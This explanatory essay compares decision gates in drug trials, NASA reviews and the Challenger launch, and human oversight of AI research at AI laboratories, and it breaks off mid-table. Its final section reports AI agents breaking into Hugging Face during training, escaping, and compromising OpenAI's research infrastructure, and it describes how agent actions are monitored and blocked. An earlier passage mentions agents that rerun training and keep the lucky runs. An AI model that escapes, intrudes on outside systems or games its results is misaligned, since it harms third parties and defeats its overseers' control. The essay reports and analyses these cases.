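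An objection takes the form of a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. After a hold, the default reverses. The company has to answer the objections and ask FDA to lift the hold. FDA must reply within 30 days, as Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) explains, but the trial can't go ahead until the agency says so. Nobody has found a problem with most applications, so a slow reviewer shouldn't block them, but once FDA has found one, its failure to reply doesn't show that the problem has been fixed.

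### How often FDA objects

In the 2013 fiscal year, FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them (8.9 percent) on hold within the 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, ahead of concerns about the trial itself and about results in animals. More than half of the held applications became active within a year, so FDA blocked fewer than 4.5 percent of all applications for more than a year.

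The rate varies with the type of product. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of first applications for plant-based drugs up to 2020 ended the first review on hold or withdrawn. Bioprocess Online (2023) reports that the FDA halted clinical activity an average of 664 times a year between 2017 and 2021, compared with 557 between 2001 and 2016. That count includes ongoing trials, so one can't divide it by the number of first applications to update the 8.9 percent figure.

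FDA thus let about 91 percent of first applications through in 2013, and it approves about 92 percent of drugs at the end of the process. Much of the effect of its gates comes before anyone files, because companies know what the reviewers look for and prepare accordingly. Pass rates alone miss this effect and make the gates look as weak as the ones Cooper complains about. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that companies fear holds and routinely submit more data than the agency needs. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by supplying only the manufacturing data that suit the first phase. A 30-day gate can therefore delay a project by far more than 30 days. To judge whether a gate with a high pass rate has any effect, one has to look at how teams prepare for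 it.

In September 2026, FDA (2026) announced a pilot intended to shorten that preparation. Each company will work with a research institution that has relevant expertise, and FDA expects to choose 8 to 10 such pairs. The agency will review parts of the application as they become ready, which should reveal problems before the 30 days begin. It can still impose a hold.

Former FDA officials doubt that this will speed up early trials much. In BioSpace's *Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*, Harpreet Singh, who used to direct one of the agency's cancer divisions, attributes most of the delay to hospitals and ethics boards. Each hospital may have its own board, which may ask for its own changes to the plan. The pilot's designers also hope to address some of this delay by encouraging ethics boards to review a trial while FDA is still reviewing it.

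### AstraZeneca's five Rs

AstraZeneca offers a rare account of what happened after a company changed how it made internal decisions. It reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010, worked out what separated successes from failures, and used the findings to create the 5R framework, which sets out what a project team has to show.

| The five Rs | What the team has to show, in outline |
|---|---|
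| Right target | Good evidence that the target plays a part in the disease |
| Right tissue | The drug reaches the target in the body and acts on it |
| Right safety | A wide enough margin between a dose that works and a dose that harms |
| Right patient | Which patients are most likely to respond |
| Right commercial potential | An advantage over the treatments patients will have by the time of launch |

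AstraZeneca added a sixth factor, the right culture, because a list of questions achieves little if teams feel they have to answer yes. The company wanted "truth seeking" and more rigorous, quantitative decisions.

The company reported that the share of its candidates getting from nomination to the end of Phase III rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

The framework may well have helped, but comparing AstraZeneca's results before and after can't show how much. The company also changed how it validated targets, chose molecules, modelled doses and tested safety during the same years, and those changes might have raised the rate even if the reviews had stayed the same. It also drew up the framework after a poor period, and results tend to improve after an unusually bad run anyway.

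A company's success rate also depends on its mix of projects. In Chancellor's data, drugs for blood diseases have a 19.1 percent chance of approval from Phase I, and drugs for respiratory diseases 4.5 percent. A company that moved from respiratory to blood diseases could quadruple its success rate without making better decisions. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that AstraZeneca's data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they don't show whether the framework works for novel biology, the case that concerned Sethi and Iqbal.

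AstraZeneca's percentage also has a counting problem, similar to the one with refused runs in HLER. It starts at nomination, so it leaves out any drug that a stricter review refuses before that point. A higher percentage therefore doesn't show whether the review refused only failures or good drugs as well. A company might nominate 100 candidates, of which 4 finish Phase III, a rate of 4 percent. If a stricter review refused 79 of the 100 and kept all 4 good ones, the rate would be 19 percent, and the company would save the cost of 79 failures. If the review kept only 11 candidates, 2 of them good, the rate would still be 18 percent, but the company would lose half its successful drugs.

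Schuhmacher and colleagues found that 17 of AstraZeneca's 129 active ingredients (13.2 percent) won a first FDA approval between 2006 and 2022, slightly below the average of the 18 companies they compared. This outside comparison doesn't settle whether the framework helped, because the period includes the bad years before it and many of the later drugs hadn't had time to reach approval. Chancellor says it is "no coincidence" that AstraZeneca has had a long run of approvals, but he offers no comparison with similar companies that kept their old reviews.

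### Why failing projects continue

AstraZeneca's emphasis on culture reflects a problem researchers call progression-seeking, where a team tries to get its project to the next stage instead of finding out whether the drug works. This often happens without dishonesty. A company may pay bonuses for getting a target number of drugs into Phase II, which gives the team a reason to design a trial its drug is likely to pass, for example by measuring a blood marker when patients care about how long they live. If the drug later fails in Phase III, the bonus has already been paid and the team has moved on, but if the team recommends stopping, its members lose their project immediately.

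Past spending can also make it hard for a company to stop a project, even though the money is gone either way. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a drug, and the next trial costs $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of leading to a drug worth $600 million. The expected return is $60 million, less than the cost of the trial, so the company should stop regardless of what it has already spent. In a meeting, though, people can mistake "we've come this far" for an argument about the drug's merits.

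Teams can also change the criteria after seeing the data. Suppose a trial misses its main goal, but the drug seemed to help women over 60, so the team presents that subgroup as a discovery and asks for a new trial. If a drug is worthless and the team checks ten separate subgroups, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit or harm at the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Filing a plan in advance prevents this in the same way as pre-registration, but the team can still set an easy criterion at the start.

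Some of this has parallels in automated pipelines. FARS was built to turn every proposal into a paper, which is an extreme version of a target for progress. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, the agents dropped their best ideas too early. An agent has no career to protect, so a developer can't assume that it will make the same mistakes as a project team.

### Stopping rules and independent committees

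A company can reduce the pressure on a decision by setting the rule before the trial starts and having someone else apply it. Large trials often have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the company. At set points, the committee compares the results of patients on the drug with those of the other patients. The company and the doctors running the trial don't see this comparison. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

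The rule has to allow for the number of checks. Suppose a drug does nothing and the committee tests the difference at the 5 percent threshold. With one test at the end, it will wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. If it runs five evenly spaced tests and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises to about 14 percent. The same effect made the agents in InnovationEval look better when they reran training and kept the lucky runs.

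Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. Under a widely used rule from Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, a trial with three evenly spaced checks can stop for success if the p-value is below about 0.0005 at the first, 0.014 at the second and 0.045 at the third. The overall rate of false success stays at 5 percent, and the last check is nearly as easy to pass as an ordinary test.

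A harder decision is whether to stop a trial because it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a trial is designed to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect the company expects. Halfway through, the patients on the drug are doing better by only half a standard error, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. If the company's original estimate of the effect is right, the trial still has about a 51 percent chance of success. If the effect is as small as it looks so far, the chance is about 4 percent. A team that wants to continue will prefer the first calculation, so the plan should specify in advance which one to use and how low the chance must fall before the trial stops.

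Committees can stop a trial because of harm, too. In 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug it hoped would replace Lipitor, its best-selling product. It had spent about $800 million on the drug. The monitoring committee found that more patients were dying on torcetrapib than without it, and Pfizer quickly ended the project. The money already spent and the sales Pfizer hoped for were good reasons to have people outside the company review the deaths.

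### Trials that merge two phases

Between Phase II and Phase III, a company normally analyses its results, decides whether to continue, discusses the next design with regulators, signs contracts with hospitals and starts recruiting again. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the intervals between trials grew by 3 months. The go/no-go decision is only one part of this interval, so the increase doesn't show that companies have become slower to decide.

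A merged Phase II/III trial removes much of the wait between phases. It is a type of adaptive trial, which *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science* describes as one where knowledge gained during the research can affect the rest of the trial. The company might begin with three doses and a placebo. At a fixed point, the monitoring committee applies a rule from the trial plan and either drops the two weaker doses or stops the trial. If the trial continues, the hospitals keep recruiting for the remaining dose, and the final analysis can include the patients from the first part.

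Combining Phase II and Phase III trials could save about three and a half years. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, which presents a financial model based on a trial in the nerve disease ALS, assumes 37 months for a combined trial and cites 6.7 years as typical for separate ones. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on one trial that needed only about 160 participants per drug, while many diseases require far larger trials.

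Merging Phases II and III keeps the gate, but the company has to do most of the thinking before the trial and write the decision rule before it has seen how the drug behaves in patients. If Phase II shows something unexpected, such as a benefit in a different group of patients, the company has less room to change its plans. The statisticians also have to correct for having picked the best of three doses, since that dose's early results were probably partly due to luck. And the company has to prepare for Phase III before it knows whether there will be one.

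### Where the comparison with automated research holds

Cost is the biggest difference. In Chancellor's figures, 72 percent of programmes stop after Phase II, so each go/no-go decision at that point saves, on average, 72 percent of the cost of Phase III. If Phase III costs $100 million, each decision saves $72 million, enough to justify months of deliberation. With the same stop rate, a decision would save about $800 of the $1,120 cost of a FARS paper, or about 72 cents on an HLER run that costs about a dollar. An early gate in a cheap pipeline therefore needs some other justification, such as protecting patient data or saving time for the papers' readers.

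The difference in stage length supports the same conclusion. A 30-day wait is less than 1 percent of a ten-year drug programme. The AI Scientist can finish a paper in 15 hours, so the same wait would last 48 times as long as the research.

Automated pipelines also produce many more candidates. The 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied took 2,092 active ingredients into trials over 17 years, while EvoMap's AutoResearch generated about 2,584 ideas in a week. No committee could give each of those ideas the attention a drug gets. A threshold that suits a single trial also lets through too many bad ideas at that volume. If 1 percent of 2,500 ideas are good, and a test detects 80 percent of the good ones and wrongly passes 5 percent of the rest, it will pass 20 good ideas and 124 bad ones. A second test on fresh data, with the same error rates, would leave 16 good ideas and about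 6 bad ones. This assumes that the two tests are independent, which is hard to ensure when the same agent designs both.

More candidates don't necessarily make later decisions easier. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that small companies using AI in drug development had a Phase I success rate of 75 percent over the latest three years, well ahead of comparable companies, but that the two groups had about the same success rate in Phase II. The group using AI is small, but the pattern suggests that AI has so far helped more with making safe molecules than with finding ones that help patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes that researchers still dispute what the Phase I advantage means, partly because most AI-derived programmes address well-understood disease biology.

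The FDA reviews a first trial because it could harm people, and most automated research, such as training a model on a public dataset, carries no such risk. The regulator's approach does fit well where an agent's work can reach people or outside systems. In the lung-scan project, somebody outside the team could judge whether it was acceptable to send the patients' scans to an outside service, without judging whether the classifier would work. Routine requests could go ahead if that person didn't object by a short deadline, but the transfer would need explicit approval.

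The independent committee is easier to adapt to automated research, because it doesn't depend on the cost or length of the work. A developer could withhold the test results from the research agent and send them to a separate program or person, who applies a stopping rule written at the start. Such a rule would have required the agents in the Kirgis study to state beforehand what result would justify giving up an idea.

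Drug companies have another advantage over most automated pipelines, because they learn within a few years whether they were right to advance a drug. A drug that passes Phase II goes on to a larger trial, whereas a paper that passes a pipeline's last gate usually gets no such test. The pipeline's developers can build a comparable record only by having someone rerun a sample of the findings they let through.

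## Engineering design reviews and the Challenger launch decision

NASA reviews a spacecraft's design many times before launch because a spacecraft, unlike a drug, often gets its first complete test on the day it flies. The space shuttle Challenger passed those reviews, but it broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by the former secretary of state William Rogers, took evidence on why engineers' warnings about a rubber seal didn't stop the flight. The shuttle programme wrongly approved the launch despite having several layers of gates, written criteria and named decision-makers.

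### Technical reviews and key decision points

An appendix to *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's systems engineering requirements, sets entrance and success criteria for the agency's technical reviews. Five of the main reviews cover a project from its first requirements to launch.

| Review | Main question |
|---|---|
| System requirements review | Would a system that met these requirements do the job? |
| Preliminary design review | Can the chosen design meet them at acceptable cost and risk? |
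| Critical design review | Is the detailed design complete enough to build? |
| Test readiness review | Are the hardware, staff and plan ready for the test? |
| Flight readiness review | Are the vehicle, crew and ground systems ready to fly? |

NASA's software engineering handbook describes entrance criteria as the activities and products a team must complete before a review can begin. Exit criteria are the decisions and actions that must follow before the review is complete. For a test readiness review, a team would normally bring an approved test plan, a record of the exact hardware version, the results of earlier tests on its parts, and a list of known faults with a decision on each. The reviewers would then ask whether the test can achieve its aim, whether trained staff and equipment are available, and whether the responsible official has accepted the remaining risk.

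The reviewers only advise. The decision to continue comes at a key decision point, which NASA (2013) describes as a gate between project phases. There, an official called the Decision Authority judges whether the project is ready for the next phase. For the largest projects, this official is the agency's associate administrator. NASA's *KDP-C* works through one such decision, on whether a science mission may move from planning to building.

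According to NASA's *General FAQs*, an independent panel called the Standing Review Board conducts the reviews that lead up to a key decision point. NASA's *Independent Review Process* lists the steps that follow. The board reports its findings and recommendations, the project team responds, and managers of the responsible NASA centre add their assessment. A higher council then makes a recommendation to the Decision Authority. The project team can answer criticism but does not make the decision, unlike the agents under review in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who decided for themselves.

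### O-ring damage at successive reviews

Each shuttle flight had its own chain of readiness reviews. The contractors certified their parts in writing at Level IV, and the managers of each project, such as the booster project, reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, was responsible for Level II. Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at headquarters, chaired the final review at Level I, about two weeks before launch.

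Morton Thiokol built the two solid rocket boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint against hot gas, with the second ring as a backup. In 1977, a pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly under load instead of closing as intended. Marshall engineers objected in several memos, one of which called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The presidential commission found no reply to the memos.

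In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA's rules required redundancy, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. By then, damage to the rings had already begun.

| Flight | What inspectors found afterwards | What the reviews did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary O-ring, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody reported it at the next Level I review |
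| February 1984 | Erosion in joints on both boosters | Level I accepted the possibility of "some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985, at 53°F (12°C) | Hot gas past the primary rings and heat damage to a backup | Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this likelier, but Level I heard nothing about temperature |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that had never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inches, and an eroded backup | Marshall imposed a launch constraint |

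The limit on acceptable damage to the O-rings rose as the damage increased. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 percent. The next year, a ring eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that a stronger leak check after assembly would find any that didn't.

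But the leak check itself caused damage. It forced air through the putty that shielded the rings, leaving holes through which hot gas could reach the rubber. When NASA raised the pressure of the check on nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 percent. At 200 pounds it was 88 percent. Engineers at both organisations knew that higher pressure made more holes, but they accepted this because they wanted proof that the ring sealed.

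### The waived constraint

A launch constraint was a formal record that a problem had to be resolved, or the flight justified despite it, before the shuttle could launch. Mulloy and a committee at Marshall imposed one in July 1985, and Mulloy then waived it before each of the next six flights. NASA required constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one or its waivers.

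In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering asked for old problems to be closed. Thiokol wrote to ask that the O-ring problem be closed, although its engineers were still working on a repair. When the commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague testified that they had rejected the request but that the staff who ran the tracking system had marked the problem closed by mistake. They said this was why the launch constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

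The dates fit this explanation only partly. Staff entered "problem is considered closed" on 23 January 1986, eight days after the Level I review, though they had recorded receiving Thiokol's request in December. Whatever the cause, the certificates for Challenger's boosters did not mention O-rings, nor did the several inches of paper from the rest of the reviews.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

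High winds postponed the launch from 27 to 28 January, and the forecast for the new time was about 26°F (−3°C). No O-ring had flown colder than 53°F. Thiokol engineers in Utah heard the forecast on the afternoon of the 27th and asked to speak to NASA. At 8:45 p.m., more than 30 people in Utah, at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida joined a conference call.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, argued that cold would stiffen the rubber and make it slower to fill the gap. He compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He had also inspected the rings from the coldest flight and found much more soot past the seal than on any other. Someone objected that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly said he couldn't put a number on the danger when asked. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against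 launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, agreed.

Mulloy disputed the analysis. He said that no launch criterion covered joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He added that with a limit of 53 degrees, the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

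Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line so that Thiokol's staff could talk privately, and they took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to put on his "management hat". The four managers agreed on two arguments: the primary ring could tolerate losing three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case, and the backup ring was in position if the primary failed. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered.

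Comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones could have strengthened the engineers' case. The managers looked only at the damaged flights and saw no pattern, because the temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees. The commission added the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all 4 of the flights at 63 or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.3 percent.

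### What the deciders were not told

Earlier that evening, Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at Marshall, had suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from rough seas but didn't mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the seals were a Level III matter because the launch wouldn't violate any criterion. At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and everyone had resolved it. Lucas was outside the launch chain and didn't pass the information on.

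The objection lost detail each time somebody passed it on. Two hours of argument were reduced to a one-page recommendation to launch, and then to a concern described as resolved. Nobody seems to have raised it at the final meeting at 9 a.m. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said they would not have launched if they had known about the 53-degree limit, though he said this after the deaths, when any other answer would have been hard to give.

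Poor communication doesn't fully explain the launch decision. Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-ring erosion in August 1985, with a list of every damaged joint, and had concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters therefore knew most of the history, but not about the launch constraint or the effect of cold. Some historians complain that most later writers have simply built on the commission's argument about poor communication. The people in authority in 1986 agreed to a risk that they only partly understood, whereas NASA's systems engineering handbook now defines acceptable risk as one that the project, its governing authority and its customers understand and agree to.

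A vague objection was similarly lost that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might damage it. One of its managers told the final meeting that the company couldn't assure NASA it was safe to fly. Rockwell never said "no-go", and NASA's managers didn't take the statement as a no. Although the ice didn't cause the accident, the commission criticised NASA for proceeding and also found Rockwell's position ambiguous.

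### The reversed burden of proof

Before an ordinary launch, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and the other managers looked for proof that the seal would fail, found none, and changed their recommendation. He said he noticed only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

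The two questions lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is thin. Thiokol couldn't show whether the seals would hold or fail at 26 degrees. If the contractor has to prove safety, the launch waits, but if the engineers have to prove danger, it goes ahead. Like the default on silence, the burden of proof determines what happens when nobody has an answer.

The engineers had almost no chance of meeting the second standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five seals had held on Challenger, so any proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. If each of the six joints between booster segments had a 10 percent chance of failing in the cold, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. An engineer asked about any single joint would still have to say that it would probably hold.

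Mulloy's complaint about new criteria deserves an answer, because criteria should exist before a decision. Nobody can list every danger in advance, but a general criterion could have barred any part from flying outside its tested conditions without evidence that it was safe there. The participants disagreed even about which temperatures the booster had been qualified for. Mulloy applied the 40-degree limit to the bulk of the propellant, which was at 55 degrees. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, replied that so much propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold, so its temperature was a poor guide to that of the seals.

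### Damage accepted as normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* uses to examine the teleconference. In her account of what she calls the normalization of deviance, each time the shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, the people responsible studied the damage, found a technical reason to accept it, and used it as the baseline for the next flight. She argues that managers didn't knowingly gamble with lives, since each decision followed from the one before and only an outsider would have noticed how far the standard had moved.

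This fits the way the erosion limits changed. The run of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Even under identical conditions, 24 flights without a disaster would be compatible with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval), and none of those flights had launched in temperatures as cold as Challenger's.

Other evidence fits Vaughan's account less well, because some insiders never accepted the damage as normal. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began an October report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it had a repair. Marshall also broke a rule by keeping the launch constraint from Level II. Vaughan's account therefore best explains the decisions of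 the managers who approved the flights. The lost objections that the commission emphasized help explain why the engineers' alarm had so little effect on those managers.

### Starliner: a refusal in 2024

NASA decided against taking a comparable risk in 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed test flight, which was planned to last about eight days. Several thrusters failed on the way. Aerospace America reports that NASA and Boeing then spent months firing the thrusters in orbit and testing them on the ground. NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty, and it landed in New Mexico that September (CGTN, 2026). The astronauts stayed until March 2025 and returned on a SpaceX spacecraft.

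The capsule's safe landing suggests the crew would probably have survived, but it doesn't show that stopping was a mistake, because a capsule with a 1 in 20 chance of killing its crew would also land safely 19 times out of 20. NASA had another way to bring the astronauts home, so the consequences of refusing were months of delay and a great deal of inconvenience. Challenger's managers could also have waited with little disruption. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, though reaching 53 degrees might have taken longer.

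The more serious error on Starliner seems to have come before launch. NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the report a year later. The agency classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes Challenger, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems among the findings. According to Aerospace America, the investigators found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry its crews at times overrode technical concerns. The refusal in orbit corrected the error late, after two people had already flown on a craft whose thrusters NASA and Boeing didn't fully understand.

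### Do projects that respect their reviews do better?

Investigators study accidents but rarely study projects that skipped a review and succeeded, so comparing many projects is a fairer test of design reviews. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, makes such comparisons in its regular assessments of weapons programmes. It has reported that programmes tend to have smaller cost overruns and delays when they have mature technology and a stable design before they commit to the next stage. One practice of this kind is to hold the preliminary design review before full development begins.

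These are correlations, and they may arise because easy programmes meet the review criteria more often. Suppose 100 easy programmes have average cost growth of 10 percent and 100 hard ones have 50 percent. If 80 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones meet their criteria, cost growth averages 21 percent among the programmes that met them and 41 percent among those that didn't, even though the reviews had no effect. A programme that is already late may also skip a criterion to save time, in which case the delay caused the omission.

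The correlation still has some value as evidence because it is consistent with the mechanism. Changing a drawing costs much less than changing a finished aircraft, so finding a fault before production should save money. But a programme manager can't use the correlation to estimate how much an extra review would save.

### What a research pipeline can borrow

Entrance criteria transfer easily because software can enforce them. In the lung-scan project, software could prevent the agent from requesting permission to run an experiment until it had a fixed version of the code, a written test for success and a list of every failed automatic check. Software outside the agent's control should compile that list, because Challenger's certificates were complete and signed but omitted the problem that mattered, and in HLER the early drafts of the rural insurance study understated its failed trend check.

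The packet should also show earlier waivers. A person who sees that the team has excused the same warning six times is better informed than one who sees only a single request for an exception. After a second waiver, say, the decision could pass to someone who hadn't granted the first.

A named decider helps only if the objections reach that person. NASA now has a standard process for handling dissenting opinions, and a pipeline can go further with little extra work by requiring each checking agent to answer go or no-go with a reason, and sending those answers to the decider without a summary by the agent under review. If a checker can't tell whether the result is sound, the answer should count as a no. This keeps the burden of proof on the research. If the classifier was tested on two models of scanner and a hospital uses a third, the team would need new evidence before the hospital adopts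 it, even though nobody has shown that the classifier fails there.

Stopping for a failed check would have delayed the shuttle far longer than it delays the lung-scan project. The booster joint dated back to a 1970s design, and Thompson estimated in 1985 that some long-term repairs would take several years. Officials at each readiness review therefore had to choose between flying with a known fault and grounding the fleet, which helps explain the waivers. The lung-scan team can correct a line of code and rerun the experiment the same day, so it has much less reason to excuse a failed check.

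When experiments are easy to rerun, a reviewer can also ask for more evidence before deciding. Boisjoly had been trying to get better data on cold rubber since October, but on the night before the launch he had to argue from photographs and a few bench tests. A reviewer who suspects that a classifier fails on scans from older machines can ask the agent to test it and wait for the result. Few automated studies would justify a standing board of outside experts, but a slower, more formal review makes sense for steps that a rerun can't undo, such as the transfer of patient data.

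## Human decisions over research and training runs at AI laboratories in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI models now give much of their own research to agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much, and both held back work they could have continued. Starting a training run resembles the lung-scan project's gate for launching an experiment, and releasing a model resembles its gate for adoption. But a model can also do harm during training, because companies now train models by letting them use computers. In July, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stopped some of its training after that attack, and again after a smaller escape in September.

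### What agents do and what people still choose

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to the company, people still choose the priorities, decide which findings to follow up, and make decisions about scaling up, pausing and releasing systems.

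OpenAI's usage data fit this description. The company classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, whose first category covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. This is limited evidence because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and an agent can steer a project with one sentence recommending that the researcher drop it.

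People also step in while the agents work. Over six months, slightly more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes. An intervention differs from a gate, since the researcher may have corrected an agent that would otherwise have carried on.

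Anthropic measures the same shift with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it does everything without any person, including finding the problem and deploying the solution. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

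At AL4, a person still chooses the task, but the level's definition doesn't specify whether the agent must ever stop for approval. Anthropic's oversight figures mostly describe monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Software checked each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand. If both figures are right, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person sees about one in every 1 to 2 million.

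People do more of the checking once Claude has written the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more. If Anthropic required a person to approve every change, code review would be a decision gate without enough review capacity.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic compiled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the size and wording of a survey on model use, and said the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. *When AI Builds AI*,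 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on this kind of automation as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### A threshold set in advance

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had written one kind of gate into its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

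OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. As in NASA's reviews, the advisers don't make the decision, but OpenAI's advisers work for the company whose model they are judging.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and then restricted Astra to research environments with stronger security. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models. Over the same week, the computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

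These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power, and that the restriction reduced the total by only about 2 percent, much less than the 59 percent suggests. Researchers presumably preferred the work they had been doing before, but if the danger lies in Astra itself, moving them to weaker models is what the restriction should achieve. It would do little to address the concerns of critics who worry more about the overall pace of AI development.

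### Stops after an incident

OpenAI made its other training decisions that summer after something had gone wrong. On 20 July, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and shut down the service that ran training workloads. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited a general commitment to slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable safety risk.

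The table lists what OpenAI stopped between July and September, including GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. OpenAI made all four decisions itself.

| What OpenAI stopped | Why | Condition for going on | Evidence | Length of the wait |
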